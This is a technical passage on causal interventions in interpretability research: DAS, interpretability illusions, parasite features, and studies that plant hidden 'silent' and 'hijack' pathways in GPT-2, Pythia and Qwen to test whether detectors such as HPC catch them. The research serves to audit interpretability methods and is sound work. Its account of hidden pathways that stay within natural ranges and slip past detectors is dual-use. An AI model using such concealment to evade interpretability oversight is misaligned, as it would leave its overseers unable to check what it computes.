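In a transformer, this can easily happen inside an MLP, whose neurons affect the rest of the model only through a matrix of output weights. In GPT-2 small, this matrix turns 3,072 neuron values into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity, three quarters of the total, have no effect on the MLP's output. These dimensions form the matrix's nullspace, and the remaining ones form its rowspace.

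Makelov and colleagues therefore split the patched direction into a disconnected part, which lies in the nullspace, and a part in the rowspace, then patch along the rowspace part alone. If most of the effect disappears, the original patch relied on the disconnected part to supply the difference between the prompts.

Makelov and colleagues tested this on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. The model needs information about which of two names came first, and some attention heads pass this information to others through the residual stream. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads, but earlier work had found that it contributes little to the task. They used DAS to find one direction for name position in this MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They then measured how much patching along each direction reduced the logit difference between the right and the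 wrong name. A reduction of more than 100 per cent means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| Patch | Reduction in logit difference | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| DAS direction in the MLP, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

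The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect, while the direction in the residual stream keeps nearly all of its own. Patching one direction in the MLP also has a far larger effect than patching the whole MLP, which is the same warning sign that appeared in the toy network.

### Is the effect an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called such effects an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had helped to develop DAS, disputed the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*.

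They argue that the check also rejects h₃, the unit the toy network uses. The direction of h₃ is (0, 0, 1), and its rowspace part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along that part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ would count as illusory.

The figure of 1.8 comes from using the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) without rescaling it, although the patching formula requires a direction of length 1. After rescaling, the patched hidden values are (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5 again, so h₃ passes. But the midway direction passes too. The toy network has a single output, so its rowspace is one line, and every connected direction has the same rowspace part once rescaled. Without rescaling, the midway direction gives 2.6 and so does better than h₃. The check therefore cannot expose the midway direction in this network, with or without rescaling. It can be informative in GPT-2, where the rowspace has up to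 768 dimensions.

A deeper objection is that the effects are simply facts about a network's geometry. Natural inputs produce variation in many directions, and that variation need not avoid the nullspace of the next layer. In the toy network, even the labels "disconnected" and "dormant" depend on the choice of coordinates. If we replace h₁ and h₂ with one coordinate midway between them and another at right angles to it in the same plane, the network computes x − x + x. The midway direction carries the first x, its partner carries −x, and h₃ carries the last x. Patching the midway direction is then no stranger than patching h₃. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy network but find it implausible that MLPs throughout real models contain pairs of pathways that cancel perfectly.

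A linear network is therefore a poor testbed for a hidden pathway, because someone can always redescribe the pathway as one of two that cancel. A unit with a threshold avoids this ambiguity if it outputs exactly zero on every ordinary input, because there is then no output for another pathway to cancel.

Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. They read an IIA of 4.2 per cent as a failure to find any structure in the MLP. In their replication, DAS reached about 4 per cent in the MLP and 70 per cent in the residual stream. They add that the reduction in logit difference can mislead. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50 per cent, but the answer doesn't change.

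This example doesn't fit the GPT-2 result well. The average logit difference was about 3.5, so a reduction of nearly half is substantial. Makelov and colleagues note that three components with effects of that size would reliably change the answer. The logit difference is the better measure for a coupling metric, which has to capture partial dependence. It gives the MLP direction a large score that patching the whole MLP doesn't support.

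Wu and colleagues make a stronger case against a second experiment, on factual recall, which trained and tested a DAS direction on the same single pair of facts. Many directions could turn one known answer into another, so success on that pair is weak evidence of how a model stores facts.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

The argument about illusions concerns one way a patch can produce an unnatural state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that almost any patch can produce one. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1, with the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. They prove that patching coordinates eventually leaves the natural region for every shape except a box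 aligned with the coordinates. They also measured this divergence in three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and Boundless DAS.

Divergence is often harmless. If a change lies in the nullspace of the next weight matrix, it doesn't affect that matrix's output. An unusual combination of values can also be harmless if later layers depend only on the sign of one of them.

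Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway. In one of their examples, a network puts a state into class A if the sum of three units is above zero. One of those units computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The natural states of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit is zero on all four. To turn a class B state into a class A state, a researcher adds the class A average minus the class B average, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

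The first B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit now outputs 0.5 while the other two stay at zero, so the network outputs A through a unit that no natural A state activates. The second B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5), and the network again outputs A, but through a unit that one of the natural A states also activates. So the same patch can use a hidden pathway on one prompt and not on another.

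The paper suggests projecting a patched state back onto the region between natural states of the intended class. In the first case this removes the switch to A. The projected state is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network doesn't classify as A even though it is the average of the two natural A states. Removing the switch therefore doesn't prove that the divergence caused it, because the projection itself can erase a decision.

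Pernicious divergence may also go unnoticed at first. In an extended version of the example, the patched state gives the expected answer until a second signal from the context rises above 0.75, and then the network switches to a third class. Without the patch, the signal could not cause this switch while it was below 1. For this reason, Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in several contexts.

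Whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim. A hidden pathway may be acceptable if a developer only wants a direction that reliably makes a model refuse, but not if the claim is that the model's ordinary refusals depend on that direction.

To reduce divergence, they add a term to the DAS loss that pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this term brought the patched states closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. They warn that this lowers the risk of activating hidden pathways but doesn't remove it, and they had no general way to tell pernicious from harmless divergence.

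### Planting silent pathways in language models

Testing methods for telling them apart requires models whose hidden pathways are known. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B (124 million to 7 billion parameters). They used an agreement task, in which the model continues "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is", and a gender task, in which it continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she".

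Each planted unit is a version of the silent unit from the second section:

a(x) = max(0, u·z(x) − b)

Here z(x) is the normalised input to a later MLP at the last token, and u is a direction. The threshold b is the highest value that u·z(x) reaches on any benchmark prompt, plus a small margin, so the pathway is guaranteed to stay inactive on those prompts but not on others.

Every planted model has 24 of these units. Half use directions along which natural activations vary a lot, so an intervention can activate them by going too far in a natural direction. The other half use directions along which natural activations hardly vary. Some units push towards the answer the intervention is meant to produce, so they can create a false success.

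The pathways come in four families, which differ in how the planted signal reaches the output:

| Family | Where the planted signal goes | Unusual activity in single units? |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | New units that write directly towards an answer or a random token | Yes |
| Hijack | One existing neuron that has a large effect on the answer | Yes |
| Distributed | 64 existing neurons | Yes |
| In-range | 128 existing neurons, each kept within its natural range | No, only the combination is unusual |

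Liu and Chen call the pathways in the first three rows unit-visible. The in-range family is the hard case because every neuron has a value it could have on an ordinary prompt.

Their interventions included copying the whole state, adding an average difference at various strengths, and several kinds of DAS. They ran 1,405,500 interventions over 928 configurations, each a combination of settings such as model, task, site, pathway family and random seed. Some configurations had no planted pathway, for comparison.

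Liu and Chen label an intervention by running it twice, once with the planted pathways on and once with them off. Suppose the logit difference in favour of the intended answer is 5 with the pathways on. If it falls to 2 with them off, the pathways supplied more than half of the margin, and the intervention counts as pathway-dominated. If it falls to −1, the answer changes, and the intervention counts as a wrong-mechanism success.

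These labels are exact for the planted pathways. A trained model might also have hidden pathways of its own, and an intervention that succeeded through one of those would count as genuine.

### Distance from natural states does not reveal the pathway

Liu and Chen tested whether wrong-mechanism successes can be caught by measuring how unnatural the patched state is. They measured its distance to the nearest natural state and its distance to a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest natural states (local PCA distance), then scored how well each measure separated wrong-mechanism successes from other successful interventions.

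On the gender task, both distances had an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model and for every family. A score below 0.5 means the wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural states than the genuine successes did. On the agreement task, the AUROC ranged from 0.20 to 0.62. Two other, more elaborate measures at the same site did better in some cases but were inconsistent.

Liu and Chen suggest that a small change is enough to tip the decision when a planted pathway supports the intended answer, whereas a genuine success often needs a larger one. The distances were better at identifying pathway-dominated interventions when failed interventions were included, with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.84. That test is much less useful, because researchers base their claims on the interventions that worked.

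Distance also fails to separate harmless from pernicious divergence. In a small synthetic classifier, Liu and Chen set each distance measure's cut-off to catch 90 per cent of the pernicious cases. At those cut-offs, the measures also flagged 93 to 100 per cent of the harmless changes in the nullspace.

### Testing the layers after the patch

Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), the detector that Liu and Chen propose, looks for the pathway in later layers:

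1. Collect ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer as the patched run.
2. Record the natural range of each later MLP neuron on those prompts, from the 0.1th to the 99.9th percentile.
3. Repeat the intervention, forcing every neuron that leaves its range back to the nearest limit, one layer at a time.
4. Measure how much of the decision disappears.

Writing LD for the logit difference after the intervention and LD_clamped for its value in the repeat run, the score is

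HPC = max(0, sign(LD) × (LD − LD_clamped)) / median of |LD| on ordinary prompts

Suppose the patched run has a logit difference of 6, clamping lowers it to 1, and a typical ordinary prompt gives 4. HPC is then (6 − 1)/4 = 1.25. If no neuron leaves its range, HPC is 0. The calculation needs the model and ordinary prompts, but no labels.

The table gives HPC's AUROC for picking out wrong-mechanism successes among all successes, averaged over configurations. The last column is for a variant that moves each later layer's activity towards nearby natural activity before clamping it.

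| Model and task | Unit-visible pathways, clamping | In-range pathways, clamping | In-range pathways, variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, gender | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 small, agreement | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
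| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The scores of 0.82 to 1.00 on unit-visible pathways are limited evidence for clamping, because the natural range of a silent unit is exactly zero. Clamping therefore switches the unit off, which is almost the same operation that produced the label. Liu and Chen treat these families as a sanity check. The in-range results are the real test, and plain clamping does well there only on GPT-2's agreement task. The variant helps in the larger models, but nothing they tried was reliably better than chance on the gender task in Qwen2.5-7B.

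The results are also somewhat less stable than the averages suggest. When Liu and Chen pooled the interventions from all configurations, the scores for unit-visible pathways on GPT-2's gender task dropped to between 0.68 and 0.77. Rerunning one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics card changed the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66 and HPC's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.76.

HPC can also miss a pathway that runs through attention or another token, because it clamps only MLP neurons at the last token. Clamping may trigger self-repair in later layers, which would distort the score. The natural ranges come from the same templated prompts that Liu and Chen intervene on, so a value outside a neuron's range might still occur on other text.

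### DAS finds the planted shortcut

DAS trains a direction to produce the intended answer, and the loss doesn't depend on how the model gets there. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with unit-visible pathways, most of its successes on the gender task were pathway-dominated:

| Model | Gender task | Agreement task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
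| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

With in-range pathways, the share on the gender task was only 6 to 25 per cent. DAS seems to use whichever route is easier. On agreement in GPT-2 small, where the model's own signal is strong, DAS made little use of the planted units. The percentages therefore depend on how strong the builders made the pathways. They also count successes in which the pathways supplied most of the margin, and some of these interventions would have succeeded with the pathways off.

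A direction trained before the planting can activate the pathways too. Liu and Chen trained DAS on the original models and applied the resulting directions to the planted models at up to four times the normal strength. When the pathways were unit-visible, 39 to 63 per cent of successes on the gender task were pathway-dominated in the Pythia models, and 31 to 60 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B.

They also ran a restricted version of DAS that should have found little. It could not use the 32 directions along which the site's activations varied most, or the direction that DAS had found in the original model. On the gender task with unit-visible pathways, it still succeeded in 12 to 26 per cent of cases in GPT-2 small, and all of those successes were pathway-dominated. In the larger models it succeeded in about 8 to 20 per cent of cases, again mostly through the pathways. A researcher who saw only the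 successes might conclude that the model stores gender in a second place.

The results differed for agreement in the Pythia models, where restricted DAS succeeded in 16 to 24 per cent of cases, but only 20 to 51 per cent of those successes were pathway-dominated. Some of the genuine signal probably lies outside the 32 excluded directions.

In GPT-2, Liu and Chen tried to steer DAS away from the pathways by adding a penalty to its loss that grows as the activity of later MLPs moves away from what is natural for the intended answer. With unit-visible pathways on the gender task, the penalty lowered DAS's success rate from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent, and the pathway-dominated share of those successes from 98.5–100 per cent to under 5 per cent. So there was a good direction through the model's own computation that ordinary DAS had not found.

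The penalty did not stop restricted DAS from relying on the pathways. It lowered the success rate, for example from 66 to 17 per cent with hijack pathways, but 92 to 100 per cent of the remaining successes were still pathway-dominated. Restricted DAS could not reach the genuine direction, so it had little to find other than the pathways.

### Do ordinary models show the same signature?

Liu and Chen also ran HPC on the four models without planted pathways, adding the name-completion task for three of them. They measured the share of successful interventions with an HPC above 1, meaning that activity outside the natural ranges supplied more than a typical margin. This share was at most 0.8 per cent in every model and task for whole-state patching, average differences and ordinary DAS.

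They applied the same cut-off to wrong-mechanism successes in the planted models to find out what such a low figure can rule out. It caught 80 to 94 per cent of those that used unit-visible pathways, but at most 2.6 per cent of those that used in-range pathways. Standard interventions on these tasks therefore seem not to rely on neurons far outside their natural ranges. They could still rely on unusual combinations of ordinary values, which this test would almost never detect.

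Restricted DAS gave more varied results. In Pythia-6.9B, with the original DAS direction and only one other direction excluded, it succeeded in 24 to 33 per cent of cases on average, depending on the task. None of its 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1, although they came from only 36 trained directions and so are not all independent tests. The result still fits the view of Wu and colleagues that genuine information can extend over many directions. If it does, an intervention can succeed outside the main directions without using a hidden pathway.

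Qwen2.5-7B was the exception, with an HPC above 1 in 49 of 154 successes on the agreement task and 10 of 71 on the gender task under the same restriction. All of these cases occurred at the last token, where whole-state patching produced none. The neurons involved were active on ordinary prompts, but the intervention pushed them outside their usual range.

Liu and Chen describe these as candidates. The unmodified Qwen model has no planted pathway, so there is nothing to switch off and no label to check the detector against. A high HPC could mean that the intervention used a hidden pathway, or that clamping disturbed later layers that would normally have compensated.

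## Can the search for a subspace create the dependence it reports?

Liu and Chen planted the hidden pathways that DAS then found. But a search can report a false dependence even in a model with no planted pathway. The search chooses a subspace because of its effect, so part of that effect may come from the selection rather than from how the model normally works.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

DAS rotates activations into new coordinates. Causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS, allows any reversible function in place of the rotation. Researchers call this function an alignment map.

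Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom makes the test empty. For any network and any algorithm that solves the same task, some alignment map makes every swap come out as the algorithm predicts. The proof covers swaps that copy values from real inputs, and it makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
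- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, computed in a suitable order, to assign separate ones to each of the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task when nobody intervenes.

The second assumption means that the network's input can be identified from its activations, so a flexible enough map can compute any variable from them. The third means that the map can convert the swapped coordinates into an activation that produces whatever output the algorithm predicts after the swap. The map then carries out the algorithm itself, like a lookup table.

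The word twin is a small example. Its activations hold H (whether the request is harmful) and W (whether it contains an alarming word). Suppose for simplicity that it refuses exactly when W is 1. Let A be 1 if H and W are equal and 0 if they differ. H and A together determine W, so a reversible map can replace the coordinates (H, W) with (H, A). In the new coordinates, the twin refuses exactly when H equals A. The table shows the effect of changing H while keeping A fixed.

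| Before the swap (H, W) | A | After the swap (H, W) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | Changes to a refusal |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | Changes to acceptance |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | Changes to acceptance |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | Changes to a refusal |

Every answer changes as the rule predicts, so IIA is 100 per cent and refusal seems to depend on harmfulness. However, the map changes W each time it converts the coordinates back. All four patched states occur on ordinary requests, so no measure of distance from natural states would flag them.

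Sutter and colleagues then tested whether training can find such maps, using reversible neural networks as the maps. They used the task from the original DAS study, in which a small network judges whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. IIA for the two equalities fell substantially in the third layer with linear maps but was nearly perfect in every layer with nonlinear ones, so where the variables appeared to be located depended on the choice of map. A nonlinear map also reached more than 80 per cent IIA on an untrained network with random weights.

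The same happened with the name-completion task in Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters, where the hypothesised variable was the order of the names. Nonlinear maps aligned this variable almost perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model began to solve the task only around training step 3,000, but a map with eight layers had near-perfect IIA at every snapshot, including the first. Linear maps came close to that only in the fully trained model. These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can already do the task.

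A low IIA can be misleading too. For one hypothesis about the small network, IIA stayed at about 50 per cent with every map, and Sutter and colleagues think their nonlinear map was too small to fit that hypothesis.

If researchers allow only linear maps, they will miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly, but if they allow any map, they can find whatever they look for. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose a level of flexibility in between, and compare the problem to an unresolved debate about how powerful probes should be. Planted models offer at least a practical limit. A builder can fit increasingly flexible maps to the word twin until one makes refusal appear to depend on harmfulness. Maps that flexible are then unsuitable for measuring the dependence in the harmfulness twin.

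### Parasite features

Linear maps can also create a false dependence. In a later paper, *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues begin with a planted negative as a thought experiment. They add one neuron to a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. The neuron is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. It has no outgoing weights, so the choice of verb can't depend on it.

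Suppose the verb depends on a separate direction in the same layer. The model continues with "are" if the value along this direction is above 0 and with "is" if it is below. Singular subjects have a value of −0.5. If we write the state as (gender, number), the base "The man next to the counter" has the state (−1, −0.5) and the source "The woman next to the counter" has the state (1, −0.5).

| Copied from the source | State after the patch | Verb |
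|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, −0.5) | is |
| Gender neuron | (1, −0.5) | is |
| Number direction | (−1, −0.5) | is |
| Both | (1, −0.5) | is |
| The direction at 45 degrees between them | (0, 0.5) | are |

The last direction is (1, 1)/√2. The two states differ by 2/√2 along it, so the patch adds (1, 1) and pushes the number value above 0, making the verb plural. The reverse swap, from a man into a sentence about a woman, adds (−1, −1), and the verb stays singular. A researcher who looked only at swaps between genders would conclude that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones.

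Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature and define it using two directions. Along the discriminative direction, all inputs with the feature have values above a threshold δ_disc, and all inputs without it have values below −δ_disc. The model gives one answer when the value along the steering direction is above a threshold δ_steer, and the other answer when it is below −δ_steer. A parasite feature combines the two directions, using the first to move the state along the second, although the model computes them independently.

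Independence is hard to define inside a network, so they offer two conditions that should together be sufficient for it. First, the directions should concern things that are unrelated in the training data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number. Second, moving the state along the discriminative direction should not shift the boundary that the steering direction sets.

A rotation reads and writes along the same direction, so only half of the gender difference ends up in the number value here. If singular subjects had a value of −1.5, the patch would raise it only to −0.5 and the verb would stay singular. A general linear map can read along one direction r and write along another, w:

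h_patched = h_base + (r·h_source − r·h_base) w

With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), the swap adds (2, 2), which is enough to raise −1.5 to 0.5. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists if the two directions are not parallel and

gap / spread > (max + δ_steer) / (2δ_disc)

Here gap is the smallest distance between any natural state and a steering threshold, max is the largest natural value along the steering direction, and spread is the largest difference along the discriminative direction between two inputs of the same class. In the example, two feminine subjects must have gender values close enough that swapping one for the other doesn't change the verb. Rotations need stricter conditions, including δ_disc > max + δ_steer.

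In the agreement experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained rotations and also a slightly more flexible kind of map, which rotates the activations and then applies a linear map to just two of the new coordinates. They trained both kinds to follow the false rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs. For swaps within a gender, the target was no change.

In Pythia-1B, the more flexible maps made gender strongly control the verb on held-out sentences. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, they multiplied the odds in favour of the false verb by about 17, compared with about 8 for rotations. In GPT-2 medium, rotations did as well as the other maps, with a factor of about 12. Sutter and colleagues leave the reason open, but standard DAS still reported a dependence that a competent model of English should not have.

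Nobody is likely to believe this result, since the unpatched model outputs "is" after "The woman". Their second experiment used a hypothesis that researchers had taken seriously.

Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99 per cent accuracy, and it might do so by computing whether the ones digits produce a carry. If so, removing the carry when the model computes 27 + 64 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had failed to find this carry variable, but a search using the more flexible map appeared to find it in layer 20.

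Two checks suggest that the search had found a parasite feature. In the first, removing the map's two coordinates lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random pairs of directions left it at 99.12 per cent on average. This is not conclusive, because the drop is slightly larger than the variation among the random pairs and the model might have compensated for the loss. In the second, more persuasive check, Sutter and colleagues trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by each number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. Every version worked at least 96.6 per cent of the time. Since a carry does not add 7 to a sum, for example, the success with 10 is poor evidence that the model uses the carry there. The model might still compute a carry in some nonlinear form.

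They also moved prompts to points across the plane of the two coordinates and recorded the model's answers. In both experiments, one diagonal separated the two classes of prompt and the other separated the two answers. When they trained a map on genuine number agreement instead, singular and plural prompts lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs.

Unlike a silent pathway, a parasite feature has a steering direction that is active on ordinary prompts. The model uses the number direction whenever a subject is plural, whereas the units that Liu and Chen added were off on every benchmark prompt. A patched state may therefore resemble one that the model reaches from other prompts, and a detector that looks for later neurons outside their natural range could miss it. Researchers also can't label the patch's success by switching the pathway off, because that would remove ordinary agreement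 too. The discriminative direction doesn't have to be disconnected from every output. Gender, for example, is used to choose between "he" and "she", but it has no effect on the verb, so its coupling to the verb's number is 0.

### How a part can exceed the whole

In the gender example, patching one direction changed the verb while copying both coordinates did not. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains when such a difference can occur and how large it can be.

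Let Δ be the difference between the source state and the base state, and let w now be the gradient of the output with respect to the state. For small changes, adding a vector to the state changes the output by the dot product of w with that vector. Copying the whole state adds Δ, so its effect is w·Δ. Patching along a direction d of length 1 adds (d·Δ)d, so its effect is

e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ)

If d₁, d₂ and so on are directions at right angles that together span the whole space, multiplying out the dot product gives

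e(d₁) + e(d₂) + … = w·Δ

The effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore exceed the whole only if the others have a negative total. For a single pair of prompts, the largest effect of any one direction is

½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|)

This is always larger than w·Δ unless w and Δ point the same way. The best direction lies midway between them. Take w = (1, −1) and Δ = (2, 1):

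| Patched | Effect |
|---|---|
| First coordinate | 2 |
| Second coordinate | −1 |
| Best direction, about (0.99, −0.16) | (1 + √10)/2, about 2.08 |
| Direction at right angles to it | (1 − √10)/2, about −1.08 |
| Whole state | 1 |

The effects of each pair of directions add up to 1. The best direction has more than twice the effect of the whole state because its patch lowers the second coordinate by 0.29, although the source prompt raises it by 1. In the gender example, w is (0, 1) and Δ is (2, 0), so the whole-state effect is 0 and the best direction has an effect of 1, which is how far the patch moved the number value.

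The correct figure depends on what the coordinates represent. Suppose the first represents harmfulness and the second politeness, and the source prompt is both more harmful and more polite than the base. Harmfulness raises the refusal score by 2 and politeness lowers it by 1, so 2.08 is close to the true effect of harmfulness and the whole-state effect is too low. But if the prompts differ only in harmfulness, which the model stores along (2, 1), the true effect is 1, and patching along the learned direction gives more than twice that. Whole-state patching is a sound reference only if the prompts differ in nothing that affects the output except the variable being tested.

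### The training objective sets the size of the effect

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the expected answer becomes more probable. It therefore rewards a direction for having a larger effect than the model's own. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, starting with the last layer's output at the final token. Everything that determines the answer passes through this state, so copying it has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole prompt, which they call the total effect, T.

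DAS with cross-entropy exceeded T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. Its median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T, depending on the model. A second DAS run started from the same directions but used a squared error that is smallest when each patch has exactly the total effect of its prompt pair. The median result was then 3.0 per cent away from T.

They could also predict the largest possible effect before training. If all pairs share one gradient direction, at an angle θ to the average change in the state, the maximum is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the whole-state effect. The median angle on tasks with two possible answers was 79.7 degrees, which gives a factor of about 3.3. The median error of these predictions was 2.1 to 5.6 per cent of the measured maximum, depending on the model. The predictions are less accurate deeper inside the network, where attention makes the response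 less linear.

Inflated effects are a particular problem for a graded testbed because the inflation can differ between models, so the metric could rank a weaker dependence above a stronger one. For example, if two models had the same planted dependence but angles of 60 and 80 degrees, an objective that rewards the largest effect would give up to 1.5 times the true value in the first model and up to 3.4 times in the second.

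Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with whole-state patching in six smaller models, at 18,221 combinations of task, layer and part of the sentence. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them, with a median excess of 0.14 T. In one movie review, copying the whole state at the verb "cherished" in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer by 0.09 T, while the DAS direction moved it by 0.86 T.

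Much of the excess came from changes in attention. When Tanyel and Ayvaz fixed all later attention weights at their base-run values, the total excess fell by 58 per cent, while the total effect of whole-state patching fell by only 10 per cent. A learned direction can make later positions attend much more to the patched token than they do when the model receives the source state.

At 4,300 sites, DAS had an effect but whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, either alone or combined with a patch to one other part of the sentence. The median DAS effect at these sites was only 0.04 T, but a researcher who mapped the effects would still mark the sites as places where the model uses the variable.

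Changing the objective helps inside the network only if the target is right. When DAS was trained with a squared error towards T, its effects still exceeded those of whole-state patching by a median of 0.09 T, because most sites carry only part of the total effect. When the target was each site's own whole-state effect, the same loss produced effects close to that target. This confirms that the objective causes the excess, but it doesn't make DAS a better measure of coupling, because the researcher must already know the whole-state effect to use it as the target.

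The excess doesn't require training. Patching along the average difference between two classes gave 0.88 times the summed whole-state effect, and patching along the average gradient gave 0.93 times, but patching along the direction midway between them gave 2.11 times.

One possible explanation for the excess over T is that the source prompts contain something that opposes the intended answer, like politeness in the example above. Some of the agreement tasks changed the noun as well as its number, for example from "minister" to "senators". Tanyel and Ayvaz built new pairs that changed only the number. The median effect of DAS was 1.20 to 2.14 times T on the new pairs, compared with 1.17 to 2.09 on the original pairs, so the change of noun can't explain the excess on those tasks.

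### Published results against the same reference

CausalGym, a benchmark with 29 grammatical tasks, ranks methods by how strongly their interventions change the answer. DAS came first, with a median score 2.1 to 3.1 times that of whole-state patching, depending on model size. Part of its lead over other methods came from an error that Tanyel and Ayvaz found in the released code. The code swapped the token positions of the base and the source, which mattered on 19 tasks. After they corrected this, probes and the difference between class averages scored close to whole-state patching, but DAS still scored higher than whole-state patching on all 19 tasks at each of the five model sizes they reran.

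DAS might have scored higher than whole-state patching because it found better places to intervene. This was tested by rebuilding the benchmark in six models and measuring whole-state patching at the places where DAS worked best. At those places, DAS's lead was 1.02 to 1.08 times its overall lead, so better places did not account for it. CausalGym also reports a score that subtracts the effect on a control task with arbitrary labels. By that measure, DAS beat whole-state patching on the median task only at the two smallest of nine model sizes.

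A published DAS direction for sentiment in Pythia-1.4B recovered 109.8 per cent of the logit difference at a site where whole-state patching recovers exactly 100. Three new training runs averaged 114.7 per cent, with an interval from 85.0 to 137.4, so the excess over 100 might be noise.

Makelov and colleagues treated their DAS direction in the residual stream of GPT-2 small as the faithful one because its effect persisted when they removed its disconnected part. Copying along this direction reduced the logit difference by 140.7 per cent, compared with 123.6 per cent for copying the whole residual vector. The direction therefore overstated the effect a little, although it had passed their check.

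Other benchmarks, such as RAVEL and MIB, mostly measure how often the patched model gives the expected answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz did not rerun those benchmarks' rankings, but their own experiments show that a method can score perfectly on accuracy even when its effect is too large. At the last layer, whole-state patching and DAS both got every test pair right in 317 of the 1,103 cases where DAS had too large an effect.

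### Controls for a learned subspace

| Control | Map that is too flexible | Parasite feature | Inflated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-state patching | Caught only if the map succeeds where the whole state fails | Caught if the prompts differ only in the feature | Caught if the prompts differ only in the feature |
| Planted negative | Caught | Caught if the model has a suitable steering direction | Caught; graded models also show its size |
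| Held-out tests | Usually missed | Usually missed | Usually missed |
| Restricted map | Caught | Less likely, but possible | Missed, unless the search covers only a small subspace |

Whole-state patching requires no training and takes only a few runs per prompt pair. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the learned direction's effect as a multiple of the whole-state effect, with an interval. If patching the whole state has no clear effect but patching the learned direction does, they advise against concluding that the model uses the site.

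The reference can be too low when the model spreads a variable over several tokens. Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the last token of each phrase and tried adding at most one other phrase, so they could have missed effects that depend on other tokens. The addition task has no useful whole-state reference, because copying the whole state from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should give 29, while the hypothesis about the carry predicts 81.

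Whole-state patching can also miss a wrong mechanism whose effect happens to be the right size. In the three-unit network of Makelov and colleagues, patching along the direction through the dormant unit had the same effect as copying all three units. Only a comparison with the effect of copying just the two units involved in that direction would have revealed the wrong mechanism.

**A planted negative** tests the whole procedure, including the map and the objective. The word twin is a good choice because it has both ingredients of a parasite feature: a readable harmfulness direction and a word direction that controls refusal. If DAS indicates that harmfulness controls refusal in the twin, its result on an ordinary model needs other support. A network with random weights is easier to make and has exposed the problem with flexible maps, but it may have no clean steering direction for a parasite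 feature to use. Even if DAS finds no false dependence in a planted negative, the ordinary model's geometry could make one more likely.

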